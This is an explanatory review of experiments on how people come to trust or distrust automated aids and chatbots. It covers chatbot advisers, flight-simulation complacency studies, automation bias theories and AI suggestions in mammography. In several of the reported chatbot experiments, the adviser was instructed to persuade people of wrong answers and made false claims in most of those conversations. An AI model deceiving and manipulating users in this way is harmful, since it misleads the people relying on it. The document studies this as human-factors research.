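The adviser argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the student. Jones and colleagues call these advisers helpful, mixed and unhelpful. The student had already answered these four questions very confidently, getting two right and two wrong, and the adviser agreed with two of the answers and disagreed with the other two. The student had little confidence in their answer to the fifth question, 21% on average. The adviser always disagreed with that answer and was right about half the time, regardless of its earlier record. After each new answer, the program showed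 the student which answer was correct.

Students with little confidence might change their answer even without advice. The researchers therefore compared the share who adopted the adviser's answer with a chance baseline,

(1 − c) / 2,

where c is the student's confidence before the conversation, as a fraction. By this formula, a student who is certain never switches by chance, and one with no confidence at all switches half the time. The baseline for the final question averaged 40%.

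On that question, 95% of students adopted the helpful adviser's answer, 80% the mixed adviser's and 61% the unhelpful adviser's. The difference between the helpful and unhelpful advisers was statistically significant (p = 0.005), but the mixed adviser's result was not clearly different from either. The conversations raised students' average confidence in their final answer from 21% to 76% but did not make them more accurate, as they were right 51% of the time before and 47% after.

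The 61% is well above the baseline, although these students had just seen the adviser marked wrong four times in a row. Following it could still be reasonable for someone with enough good experience of chatbots. If that experience is worth 18 correct answers out of 20, a Bayesian with a fixed record would put the adviser's reliability at 18/24, or 75%, after four errors. But the students' ratings do not fit this explanation. Asked at the end how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation, they gave the unhelpful one 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the helpful one, even though most had just taken the unhelpful one's advice.

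The students also could not tell why the adviser was so often wrong. They rated honest error and an instruction to mislead as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The reason for the errors matters because an adviser that did not know four answers may still know the fifth, while one instructed to mislead will probably do so again.

### High initial reliance

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students and no feedback. The table gives the share of students who adopted the adviser's answer to the final question.

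| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback (Experiment 1) | Without feedback (Experiment 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students were equally likely to follow an adviser that had been right four times and one that had been wrong four times.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it after errors, but do not build it up through successes. The table also helps to explain why this seems to contradict Experiment 1, where the helpful adviser became more persuasive over the first four questions. When it disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student over 80% of the time on the first question and 95% on the fourth. The figure fell from 77% to 54% for the mixed adviser and from 56% to 35% for the unhelpful one.

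The rise is small enough to be compatible with this conclusion. Only about 20 students in the helpful group disagreed with the adviser on any one question, so an increase of 15 percentage points amounts to about three people. By the final question, students who had received feedback on four successes followed the adviser only 5 points more often than students who had received no feedback, while those who had received feedback on four errors followed it 28 points less often. These comparisons are approximate because the two experiments took place at different times with different students.

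However, when an adviser already persuades 90% of people, its successes can't raise that share by much, so a fair test of whether successes build trust needs a harder question.

### The first wrong answer after four right ones

The third experiment randomly assigned its 420 students to receive feedback or not, which removed the weakness of comparing separate experiments. Students had to defend the correct answer they had been most confident in, with an average confidence of 95%, against an adviser that always argued for the wrong one. The chance baseline was only about 3%. About half of the students received a hint instead of a conversation. The hint was a single message that stated which answer was correct and gave no reasons.

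| | Adviser right on all four earlier questions | Adviser wrong on all four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The helpful adviser was right four times in a row before it failed on the final question. In conversations with feedback, where students knew about this record, 67% made a commission error by giving up a correct answer to follow the adviser, compared with 38% without feedback. Jones and colleagues do not report a separate test of this difference, but if the two groups were about equal in size, the p-value would be about 0.004.

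Feedback on four successes raised reliance by 29 points here, and feedback on four errors lowered it by 27. People can therefore gain trust in a chatbot as well as lose it, at least when they start out sure of their own answer. This qualifies the researchers' overall conclusion, which is based mainly on situations where reliance was already near its maximum.

The students who accepted the helpful adviser's wrong advice may still have judged reasonably. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose a student's confident answers are right 55% of the time, and the student estimates the adviser's reliability at 5/6 after seeing it succeed four times. That is the Bayesian estimate for someone who began by treating every level of reliability as equally likely. If their errors are unrelated and they disagree, the adviser has an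 80% chance of being right. These students had also learned from feedback that they were wrong in both of their earlier disagreements with the adviser. In the ship experiments, people accepted advice more often when they thought the aid was more reliable than they were, and here the feedback changed students' estimates of both the adviser's reliability and their own.

Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser persuaded 48% of students and the helpful one 38%, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.35). Together with the nearly identical figures in Experiment 2, this result shows that students without feedback did not learn to rely more on the better adviser, but not that a bad record makes a chatbot more persuasive.

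The hints followed the same pattern at a lower level. Averaged over the other conditions, conversations persuaded 42% of students and hints 17%, so the chatbot's arguments had a large effect of their own. With feedback, a good record raised the share of students persuaded by 46 percentage points in conversations and 19 points for hints. The benefits were more similar when measured in odds. A good record multiplied the odds of following the advice by about eight in conversations and five for hints, and this difference was not significant (p = 0.57). The students may have learned whether the adviser's answers were a good guide, without forming a bond through conversation.

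### Chatbots compared with people

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions, and everyone received feedback. This time the final question was one the participant had answered about as confidently as the earlier ones.

When the adviser disagreed on the first question, the chatbot persuaded 83% of people and the human advisers 50%. On the final question, a chatbot with a helpful record persuaded 90% and one with a mixed record 55%. The record had no clear effect for human advisers, who persuaded 51% with a helpful record and 45% with a mixed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50).

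This appears to reverse the result of the camouflage experiments, in which students neglected automated aids more than human ones, but the human advisers here were a weak standard of comparison. They had no special knowledge of the questions, and in 48% of conversations they had to argue against the answer they had originally chosen. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot. A participant who hears a bad argument for an answer that turns out to be correct has good reason to think the adviser was just lucky. The result provides little evidence of how people would compare a chatbot with a doctor or an engineer.

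It is less certain that the helpful chatbot's record made it more persuasive than it had been at the start. The planned comparison showed a nonsignificant rise from 83% on the first question to 90% on the last (p = 0.22). That comparison puts the last question at a disadvantage, because the chatbot argued for a true answer only half the time on the last question and much more often on the first. When Jones and colleagues used first questions with a similar mix of true and false answers, the rise was from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), but a further analysis that used all the first questions and adjusted for whether the chatbot's answer was true gave p = 0.10. An AI system may also gain little trust by correcting someone else. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, found that people trusted a human course adviser less after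 errors but did not trust the AI that visibly corrected them any more.

### Errors that pass for successes

Students without feedback failed to learn from four wrong answers, possibly because they remembered most of those answers as right. A person with no other information will probably count advice as correct if they end up agreeing with it.

The figures from Experiment 2 allow a rough calculation. The unhelpful adviser agreed with each student on two questions, both of which the student had got wrong, so these errors would have looked like successes. On the other two, the student began with the right answer, and the adviser talked them out of it 53% of the time. The student would then see about

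2 + 2 × 0.53 = 3.1

successes out of four. The helpful adviser won 83% of its disagreements, which gives 3.7. One adviser was always wrong and the other always right, but by this count their apparent records differ by only about half a success. A student who remembers no failures may therefore be recalling a run of correct answers that never happened.

This account goes beyond what the researchers measured, since they did not ask which answers the students remembered as right. It also doesn't explain why students followed the unhelpful adviser as often as the helpful one on the final question. They had rejected nearly half of the false claims that contradicted them, and at the end of Experiment 2 they rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Jones and colleagues suggest that students may be sure enough of an answer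 to keep it without being sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. A difference of half a success may also have been too small to detect in groups of 35 to 50 students, most of whom followed the adviser anyway.

To test this directly, researchers could ask students after the session whether the adviser had been right on each of the first four questions. If students count the errors they accepted as successes, their reliance on the adviser's final answer should depend more on how many earlier answers they thought were right than on how many actually were.

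People's ability to catch a false claim depended on how confident they already were. In a combined analysis of all four experiments, when participants began with 50% confidence, the chatbot was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive arguing for a true answer than for a false one. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points, mostly because people who were confidently right, and so least needed advice, were harder to mislead. In Experiment 3, bare hints did not help students notice errors. Without feedback, they accepted 25% of true hints that contradicted their answers and 32% of false ones.

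Earlier studies suggest more strongly that people can judge advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessed the dates of historical events and could recognise a poor adviser from very implausible estimates. Suggesting 1450 for the signing of the American constitution reveals more ignorance than picking the wrong one of two options. In a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung, people put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. Such agreement is a guide to an adviser's quality if people's own answers are mostly right.

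The chatbot experiments removed this second clue, because every adviser agreed with the student on exactly two of the first four questions. Outside the laboratory, agreement can be informative. In the earlier camouflage example, a person who was right 80% of the time agreed with a 90% reliable aid on 74% of slides, but would agree with an adviser who guessed between two options on only 50%. If the person is right only 55% of the time, as participants were when they felt very confident, they would agree with the reliable aid on 54% of slides and with the guessing adviser on 50%, so agreement is almost uninformative.

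The design was artificial in other ways too. A chatbot instructed to persuade made false claims in 94% of the conversations where it defended a wrong answer. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and all five conversations took place in one session. Ordinary chatbots make fewer errors and do not normally set out to defend them, so people may learn about their reliability more slowly or recognise their errors more easily.

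### Reactions to an apparent mistake

If people without feedback notice a mistake, they may still rely on the AI less for a while. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, looked for this in an experiment on age guessing. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here how the AI arrives at its recommendations.) Their 377 participants each saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. Participants then saw whether an AI classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. They never learned the person's true age.

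The researchers counted an apparent AI mistake when a participant was at least 90% sure, the AI contradicted them, and they moved their estimate by 5 points or less. They included only participants who had already changed an estimate at least once, to exclude people who had ignored the AI completely until then. There were 3,122 such cases. Participants changed their estimate on the next photograph in 10.7% of them, compared with 22.0% otherwise.

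Most of this gap probably reflects differences between people. Suppose one person changes 5% of their estimates and another changes 40%, and neither ever reacts to an earlier mistake. If the AI contradicts each of them 100 times when they are very sure, the first will hold firm 95 times and the second 60 times. They will change their next estimate about 19% of the time after these 155 apparent mistakes, and about 36% of the time after the other 45 contradictions. The rates differ because the person who rarely changes an estimate accounts for 95 of the 155 apparent mistakes but only 5 of the other 45 contradictions.

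Kovach and colleagues compared participants with their own usual behaviour and allowed for the round, the current recommendation and the participant's first estimate. This shrank the gap from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7, which was no longer significant (p = 0.18). After an apparent mistake, participants also moved an average of 0.7 points less towards the AI's recommendation, a significant difference (p = 0.02). The experiment therefore offers at most weak evidence that one apparent error makes people ignore the next recommendation.

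Participants often doubted themselves when the AI contradicted them. When they had put the probability that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI disagreed, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. This was generally sensible, because the AI was right about 76% of the photographs, while the participants' first estimates were on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time. In many cases where the AI seemed wrong, the participant must have been wrong instead.

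The accuracy of participants' judgements showed no clear trend over the 160 photographs, which fits the lack of learning in the chatbot experiments. The researchers had told half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but this made little difference. Those participants later estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% for the others, and the two groups revised their estimates in much the same way.

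### When people can see the errors

Feedback does not guarantee good calibration. In the experiment reanalysed by Biswas and colleagues, people left two-thirds of their estimates unchanged despite receiving feedback after every answer. On average, the estimates moved about half as far as a Bayesian's would have, but those that changed moved about 95% as far. People may therefore have underreacted mainly by not changing their estimates, although the 95% figure is probably too high because small shifts may go unreported.

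In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) made errors even easier to see. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. Participants could compare each result with a sketch of the intended diagram, then saw a summary of how often the tool had failed. It failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

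The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants who cared only about their expected winnings, and who assumed the tool would keep succeeding at the same rate, should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The average bid therefore fell by only 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20. Participants' doubts about their own ability to write prompts could explain why the bids were low, but not why they varied so little. If such doubts had reduced the tool's value by the same proportion in every group, cutting 45 cents to 27, the average bid after five errors would have been 15 cents rather than 21. In Lee and See's terms, the bids had poor resolution, even though participants had seen the exact error rate and did not need to remember it.

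Errors on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on complex ones (23 cents compared with 25, p = 0.16), though they did lower participants' general expectations of AI slightly more. The bidding result differs from the target-detection experiments by Madhavan and colleagues, in which people trusted an aid less after errors on easy targets. A likely reason is that Anthis and colleagues showed every failure and then reported the total, which made both kinds of error equally visible.

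## A flight simulation and missed automation failures

The people who bid on the drawing tool had seen all its failures, but an operator who supervises an aid while doing other work has to look for its failures and may not look often enough. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how many failures people detected in this situation. They call their results the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. An earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gives more detail on what appears to be the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments.

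### Three tasks and an imperfect monitor

Twenty-four adults used a computer flight simulation displayed in three windows. In one window they used a joystick to keep a drifting symbol in the centre. In another they switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two tanks at a set level. The third showed four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale. A malfunction made a pointer waver around a point away from the middle.

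The aid monitored the gauges. When it detected a fault, a red light came on and the aid corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press a key. After that the program corrected the fault, so a participant who had been looking elsewhere might never learn of it.

Participants first practised all three tasks by hand, with instructions to give them equal attention. The experimenters then told them that the aid would take over the gauges and that they should concentrate on tracking and fuel. They added that the aid was not completely reliable and that participants still had to catch whatever it missed.

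Each participant completed four 30-minute sessions, divided into ten-minute blocks with 16 malfunctions each. For some participants the aid's reliability stayed the same, and for others it alternated from block to block, starting either high or low.

| Condition | Aid's reliability | Failures per block | Failures in the first ten blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, high | 87.5% | 2 | 20 |
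| Constant, low | 56.25% | 7 | 70 |
| Variable | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | 2 and 7 in turn | 45 |

For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the aid off in every condition, and participants had to catch all the malfunctions themselves.

### Detection under constant and variable reliability

Participants with the variable aid soon caught most of its failures, and more than 80% after the fourth block. The detection rate stayed low for participants with a constant aid. The two groups had detected malfunctions about equally well without an aid, and they responded equally fast to the failures they caught.

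The gap between the groups was statistically significant in every block from the second onwards, and the 1993 paper describes it as substantial after about 20 minutes. The variable group was already somewhat ahead in the first block, but that lead must have been due to chance because no one's aid had changed yet. Some of the gap in the second block may therefore reflect chance differences between the people in each group, but those differences would not explain why the gap kept growing.

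When the experimenters switched off the aid, participants who had used a constant one improved but did not catch up with the others.

The operator and the aid together also caught more malfunctions in the variable condition. An aid that alternates between the two reliability levels catches 72% of malfunctions on average. If the operator catches 80% of those it misses, the combined rate is 94%. With an aid fixed at 87.5%, the operator would have to catch 55% of the aid's misses to reach the same rate. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could limit combined performance even with an aid that is right 99% of the time or more, but that reliability is well above the range they tested.

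Parasuraman and colleagues removed the competing tasks in their second experiment. With only the gauges to watch, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the aid's reliability varied.

### Why varying reliability might keep people checking

The researchers had predicted the difference from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed attitude that a person forms on first encountering a device and strengthens each time the device behaves the same way. On this view, people soon settle on an opinion of an aid that behaves consistently and stop reassessing it, but they don't form a settled opinion if its behavior keeps changing.

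Another possible explanation is availability, meaning that participants with the variable aid checked more because its failures were fresh in their memory. But if the number of failures people remembered determined how often they checked, participants with constant low reliability should have checked the most, because their aid failed seven times in every block and the variable aid failed 4.5 times on average. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two constant conditions, which they called somewhat surprising.

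People can only remember failures they noticed, which weakens this argument a little. Someone who catches a third of seven failures has seen about two, roughly as many as someone who catches both failures of the more reliable aid. People who check less therefore see less of the evidence that they should check more. A burst of seven failures after ten minutes with few failures might also be more memorable than seven failures in every block, but nobody asked the participants which failures they remembered.

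Participants might instead have trusted the variable aid less. A running estimate of its reliability would move between about 56% and 88% and rarely stay outside that range for long. If how much people check depends only on their estimate, and they check more when it is lower, participants with the variable aid should have caught more failures than those with constant high reliability but fewer than those with constant low reliability. Instead they caught many more than the constant-reliability participants as a whole. Lower trust could explain this only if the changes in reliability themselves reduced trust, for example by making the aid seem unpredictable.

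Another possibility is that a sudden change, such as an increase in failures, surprises people and makes them check the gauges more often. The last 20 minutes partly support this. Switching off the aid was the largest change, and it made the constant group more alert. But that group still caught fewer malfunctions than the variable group, although both now had the same task. The earlier blocks must have left some lasting difference, such as a more open attitude to the aid or a better habit of scanning the gauges.

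The experiment therefore counts against explanations based only on the number of remembered failures or on estimated reliability, but it doesn't show whether changes in reliability hold people's attention or prevent the fixed attitude Langer described. An experimenter could test this by varying an aid's reliability for the first hour and holding it constant for the second. Detection of the aid's failures should decline over the second hour if changes hold attention, but stay high for longer if early variation prevents a fixed attitude from forming. Ratings of trust after each block would show whether people had come to distrust the aid.

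### Later experiments on reliability and monitoring

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges from the edge of the screen to the middle and found the same difference between constant and variable reliability. People with an aid of constant reliability still monitored it poorly, so the gauges' position cannot have been the whole cause.

The finding that the level of reliability makes no difference has held up less well. May and colleagues (1993) found that people caught more failures when the aid was less reliable, though they still did worse than people who monitored by hand. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) also linked complacency to highly reliable aids, particularly when nobody had explained the aid's behaviour.

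The original experiment could easily have missed such an effect. If its groups were equal in size, only six people used the constant high-reliability aid and six used the constant low-reliability one. A difference between groups that small has to be about 1.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The more reliable aid also failed only twice per block, so each person's detection rate in a block could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

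If detection improves as reliability falls, remembered failures and lower trust may have some influence. But they would not explain why people stayed more alert with an aid whose reliability varied than with constant aids that failed just as often on average.

The computer model in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* is a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. It reproduces the basic decline in monitoring and the effects of variability, task complexity, and returning control to the operator from time to time. One learning process could therefore produce all four results, but a good fit does not establish that people learn this way.

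### Competition for attention

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes complacency to how people divide their attention. Tracking and fuel management need constant work that nobody else will do. An automated aid already monitors the gauges, so a person who trusts it shifts attention from the gauges to the other tasks. On this account, the shift need not be deliberate.

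The second experiment fits this explanation, since the effect disappeared when the competing tasks were removed. But participants detected failures so well in that experiment that reliability had little room to make a difference. People with nothing else to do also lose nothing by watching the gauges, however much they trust the aid. The result suggests that competing tasks were necessary for complacency in this simulation, but it does not suggest that trust was irrelevant.

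Another experiment from the 1992 report provides more direct evidence of competition. Parasuraman and colleagues had software take over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time. When it took over tracking or fuel management, participants monitored the gauges faster and somewhat more accurately, although the gain in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance. The benefit shrank with practice, presumably because the manual tasks came to need less attention.

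Incident reports support the same conclusion. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason. However, such reports usually come from the crews involved, and a pilot may find it easier to admit being busy than trusting the autopilot too much.

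### The aid as a substitute for searching

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues offered a different account in 1998. They described automation bias as using an aid's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for vigilant searching. Their account assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. For example, a pilot waits for an alert instead of comparing the altimeter with the flight plan, and assumes all is well if none comes.

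This account and the attentional one make different predictions when a person has only one task. If people use the aid to save effort, they should sometimes do so even when nothing else competes for their attention. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single-task settings, including searching medical images for cancer and interpreting heart recordings.

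The difficulty of checking could explain why these findings differ from those of the flight simulation. A person can check a gauge at a glance, so someone with no other task saves little effort by relying on the aid. Checking a medical image means searching all of it again, so the temptation to accept the aid's answer remains even without other tasks. Competing tasks would then be only one reason checking is hard. An experiment could test this by making the gauges harder to read while keeping monitoring as the only task.

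### Overtrust

A third account attributes missed failures to the operator's overtrust in the aid. The accounts are partly compatible. Parasuraman and Manzey call complacency and automation bias responses "induced by overtrust", which is why Jovchevski and colleagues classify Parasuraman and Manzey's review as an overtrust account. Overtrust could be why operators stop watching the gauges, while the competing tasks determine what they attend to instead.

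Mosier and Skitka put less weight on beliefs. In a study published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that believing computers make better decisions was only weakly related to committing commission errors. In earlier work, the same belief had strongly predicted whether people followed a recommendation that contradicted the available information. Skitka and colleagues attributed the difference to how easily people could get that information. Beliefs about computers matter a great deal when the information is in plain view, because a person then has to choose between it and the aid. When finding it takes effort, much depends on whether the person looks at all.

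Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In weak bias, a person follows the aid without consulting contrary evidence that is readily accessible, which can be a simple failure to look. In strong bias, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the aid anyway.

In a 1992 simulation by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied. With a traditional checklist, 25% of pilots made the same error. These commission errors alone do not show whether each pilot never looked at the engine instruments or saw them and believed the checklist anyway.

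Missed failures in the flight simulation are ambiguous in the same way. A participant who did not respond may not have looked at the gauge, may have looked without taking in the reading, or may have noticed the shifted pointer and believed the green light instead. The last was probably uncommon, because participants in the second experiment caught nearly every failure even though the same green light stayed on. Most misses in the first experiment were therefore probably cases of weak bias.

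Overtrust also doesn't explain some cases in which people keep using an aid. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students corrected the position of a marker and sorted characters into letters and numbers, and could use an aid for the sorting. Only 35% used the aid under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, which is little sign of excessive trust, but the share did not fall after the aid failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the aid the whole time it was failing. The increase under high workload suggests that people used the aid partly to free their attention, whatever they thought of its accuracy.

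### When a missed failure is not complacency

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of incidents, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". A missed failure in the flight simulation is evidence that the person was not looking at the right moment, but it does not show that they should have been looking, so it is not enough to establish that their assumption was unjustified.

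Moray and Inagaki made this objection in 2000. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything all the time, so even an optimal monitor will miss some failures. To establish complacency, a researcher must compare how often the person checked with how often an optimal monitor would have checked. They also objected to the word itself because, in their view, quoted in Aerossurance's article on safety investigations, *Complacency*, calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming the operator for failing to detect signals.

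A calculation based on the simulation illustrates the objection. Suppose a participant loses 1 point through poorer tracking with each look at the gauges and 20 points for each missed failure. A failure remains visible for ten seconds. Someone who looks every ten seconds makes 60 checks in a ten-minute block and catches every failure, while someone who looks every 20 seconds makes 30 checks and catches half on average. The table shows the total points lost per block.

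| How often the participant checks | Aid fails twice | Aid fails seven times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 40 | 140 |
| Every 20 seconds | 50 | 100 |
| Every 10 seconds | 60 | 60 |

With the more reliable aid, the best policy is never to check, so a participant who follows it will miss both failures without having done anything wrong. The best policy with the less reliable aid is to check every ten seconds, and someone who catches only half the failures is checking too little.

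The result depends on the costs. If there are n failures in a block, each check catches n/60 of a failure on average, as long as checks are at least ten seconds apart. Checking pays if

cost of a missed failure > (60/n) × cost of a check.

The threshold is 30 checks for the more reliable aid and about 9 for the less reliable one. If participants lost 100 points for a missed failure instead of 20, they should check every ten seconds with either aid. People monitoring real systems would rarely face such an all-or-nothing choice, because the first few checks can fit into quiet moments, while later ones interrupt other work.

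Parasuraman and colleagues mention no such costs in their account of the instructions. They told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel but also to catch every failure, and let them decide how to balance these goals. The detection rates alone therefore cannot show that anyone with the constant high-reliability aid checked too little.

Even the finding that complacency affects experts and persists despite practice is open to this objection. If checking rarely is a sensible use of limited attention, we would expect people to keep doing it as they gain experience.

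### Replies to the objection

The comparison between groups provides a partial answer. Participants with the variable aid caught far more failures than those with constant aids, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in tracking. If the extra checks had interfered much with tracking, the variable-aid group should have tracked worse. People with the constant aids could apparently have caught many more failures with little loss in tracking, which is close to what Moray and Inagaki's standard requires. However, with 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest loss.

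The example also suggests that no single trade-off between checks and missed failures could make everyone's behaviour optimal. If avoiding a missed failure was worth fewer than nine checks, nobody should have watched the gauges, so participants with the variable aid checked too much. If it was worth more than nine, participants with the constant low-reliability aid should have looked every ten seconds, yet they did not do detectably better than those whose aid failed only twice per block. This argument assumes that people knew how often the aid failed, but they could learn this only by checking, and someone who stopped early might never find out.

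Differences between people offer another way to test whether operators miss automation failures because they sensibly give priority to their manual tasks. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a 20-item questionnaire on attitudes to automation, intended to measure a person's potential for complacency. One item asks whether cash machines save time compared with a bank teller. Gawron reports that Prinzel and colleagues (2001) gave the questionnaire to 40 students, who then monitored an automated system while tracking a target and managing fuel. High scorers did worse than low scorers at both monitoring and tracking. If they had neglected the automated task to do the manual ones better, they should have tracked the target at least as well as the low scorers.

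But the questionnaire may measure more than an attitude to automation. Its scores correlated at 0.71 with scores for everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, and at 0.60 with proneness to boredom. High scorers may simply have been less attentive and would have missed things with or without an aid. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) examined trust more directly and found that people who trusted an aid more tended to monitor it less effectively. That fits the overtrust account, though a correlation does not show that trust caused the poor monitoring.

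The most direct reply is to count checks as well as missed failures. Sanchez could do this in the farm-vehicle experiment because drivers had to hold down a key to see outside. In the flight simulation, all the gauges were always visible, so an experimenter would need to cover them until the participant asked to look, or track the participant's eyes. Covering the gauges gives an exact count but makes each check take more effort, which changes how often participants should check. Eye tracking adds no effort to a check but records only where people looked, and someone can look straight at a pointer without noticing that it has moved. Either way, the experimenter would also have to decide how much missed failures and poor performance on the tracking task should count, for example by tying participants' pay to both, before concluding that they checked too rarely.

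## Mammogram reading, coding agents and the first wrong output

The aid in the flight simulation failed at least twice every ten minutes, so anyone watching the gauges would soon see a mistake. Many real aids fail so rarely that a person can use one for months before its first error. Molloy and Parasuraman studied this situation in 1996 with an automated system that failed only once. They examined how task complexity and time spent watching affected people's chances of noticing the failure.

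### The first-failure effect

People tend to respond worse to an aid's first failure than to later ones. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. According to lecture slides from NASA, it happens because the first failure surprises people, who do not expect the aid to fail at all.

The slides also list problems that can follow any failure. Operators may notice the failure too late, as in the China Airlines barrel roll, where the crew did not monitor engine thrust. They may notice it but not understand what is wrong, because they have not been controlling the system themselves and cannot see what it is doing. They may also have lost the manual skills they now need.

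These problems make the effect of surprise hard to isolate. If an operator does worse after a first failure than someone who has always worked by hand, the operator may be surprised or just out of practice. Comparing the operator's responses to the first and second failures is more informative, but by the second the operator has also had a chance to practise responding.

Each person can have only one first failure with an aid, so an experiment gets one yes-or-no result per participant. It needs about 40 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between detection rates of 50% and 80%. Bailey and Scerbo also used a single automation failure, which their participants had to detect over three sessions while flying a simulated aircraft by hand and monitoring several displays.

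### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared these two kinds of error at the first failure. Earlier comparisons in decision aiding were flawed because participants had more reason to expect one error than the other.

Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process control system. Some had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Without warning, it then gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group never had an aid.

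While the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Wrong advice and missing advice both reversed these gains, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People whose aid gave no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues interpret as complacency.

That interpretation needs caution because anyone who loses a good aid will do worse than they did with it. Complacency would have to show up as worse performance than the control group's. Even someone paying full attention could fall short of the control group through lack of practice, because the control group had diagnosed every earlier problem by hand, while the others had got used to receiving the answer.

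Missing advice is also less harmful if people can see that it is missing. Someone who knows there is a problem but gets no diagnosis knows they have to work it out themselves. But in the flight simulation, participants saw the green "OK" light even when the aid had missed a fault. The finding that wrong advice does more damage than missing advice may therefore not apply when people take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

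### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists, who have the training to reject bad advice that students in a simulation might follow because they know little about the task. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting categories. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

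The first two columns of figures show how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The last column combines them, on the assumption that those figures describe the 40 later mammograms.

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | All 40 mammograms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

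Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the AI overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, inexperienced radiologists were more easily swayed, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

Yet a radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. The inexperienced group did worse. On average, they were right on about two of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions but wrong on about six of the 28 with correct ones. They had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, and trusting every suggestion less would not have solved that.

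The gap between the columns includes both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. The two can't be separated because, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with reading without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time without AI, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have been right 40% of the time, correct suggestions raised it by 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by 20.

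The design also cannot show what effect the ten correct suggestions had, because every radiologist saw them. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that they served to establish the system's credibility, but isolating their effect would require a second group whose first ten suggestions included errors. The accuracy figures average over all 12 wrong suggestions, so they do not show whether the first misled radiologists more than the last.

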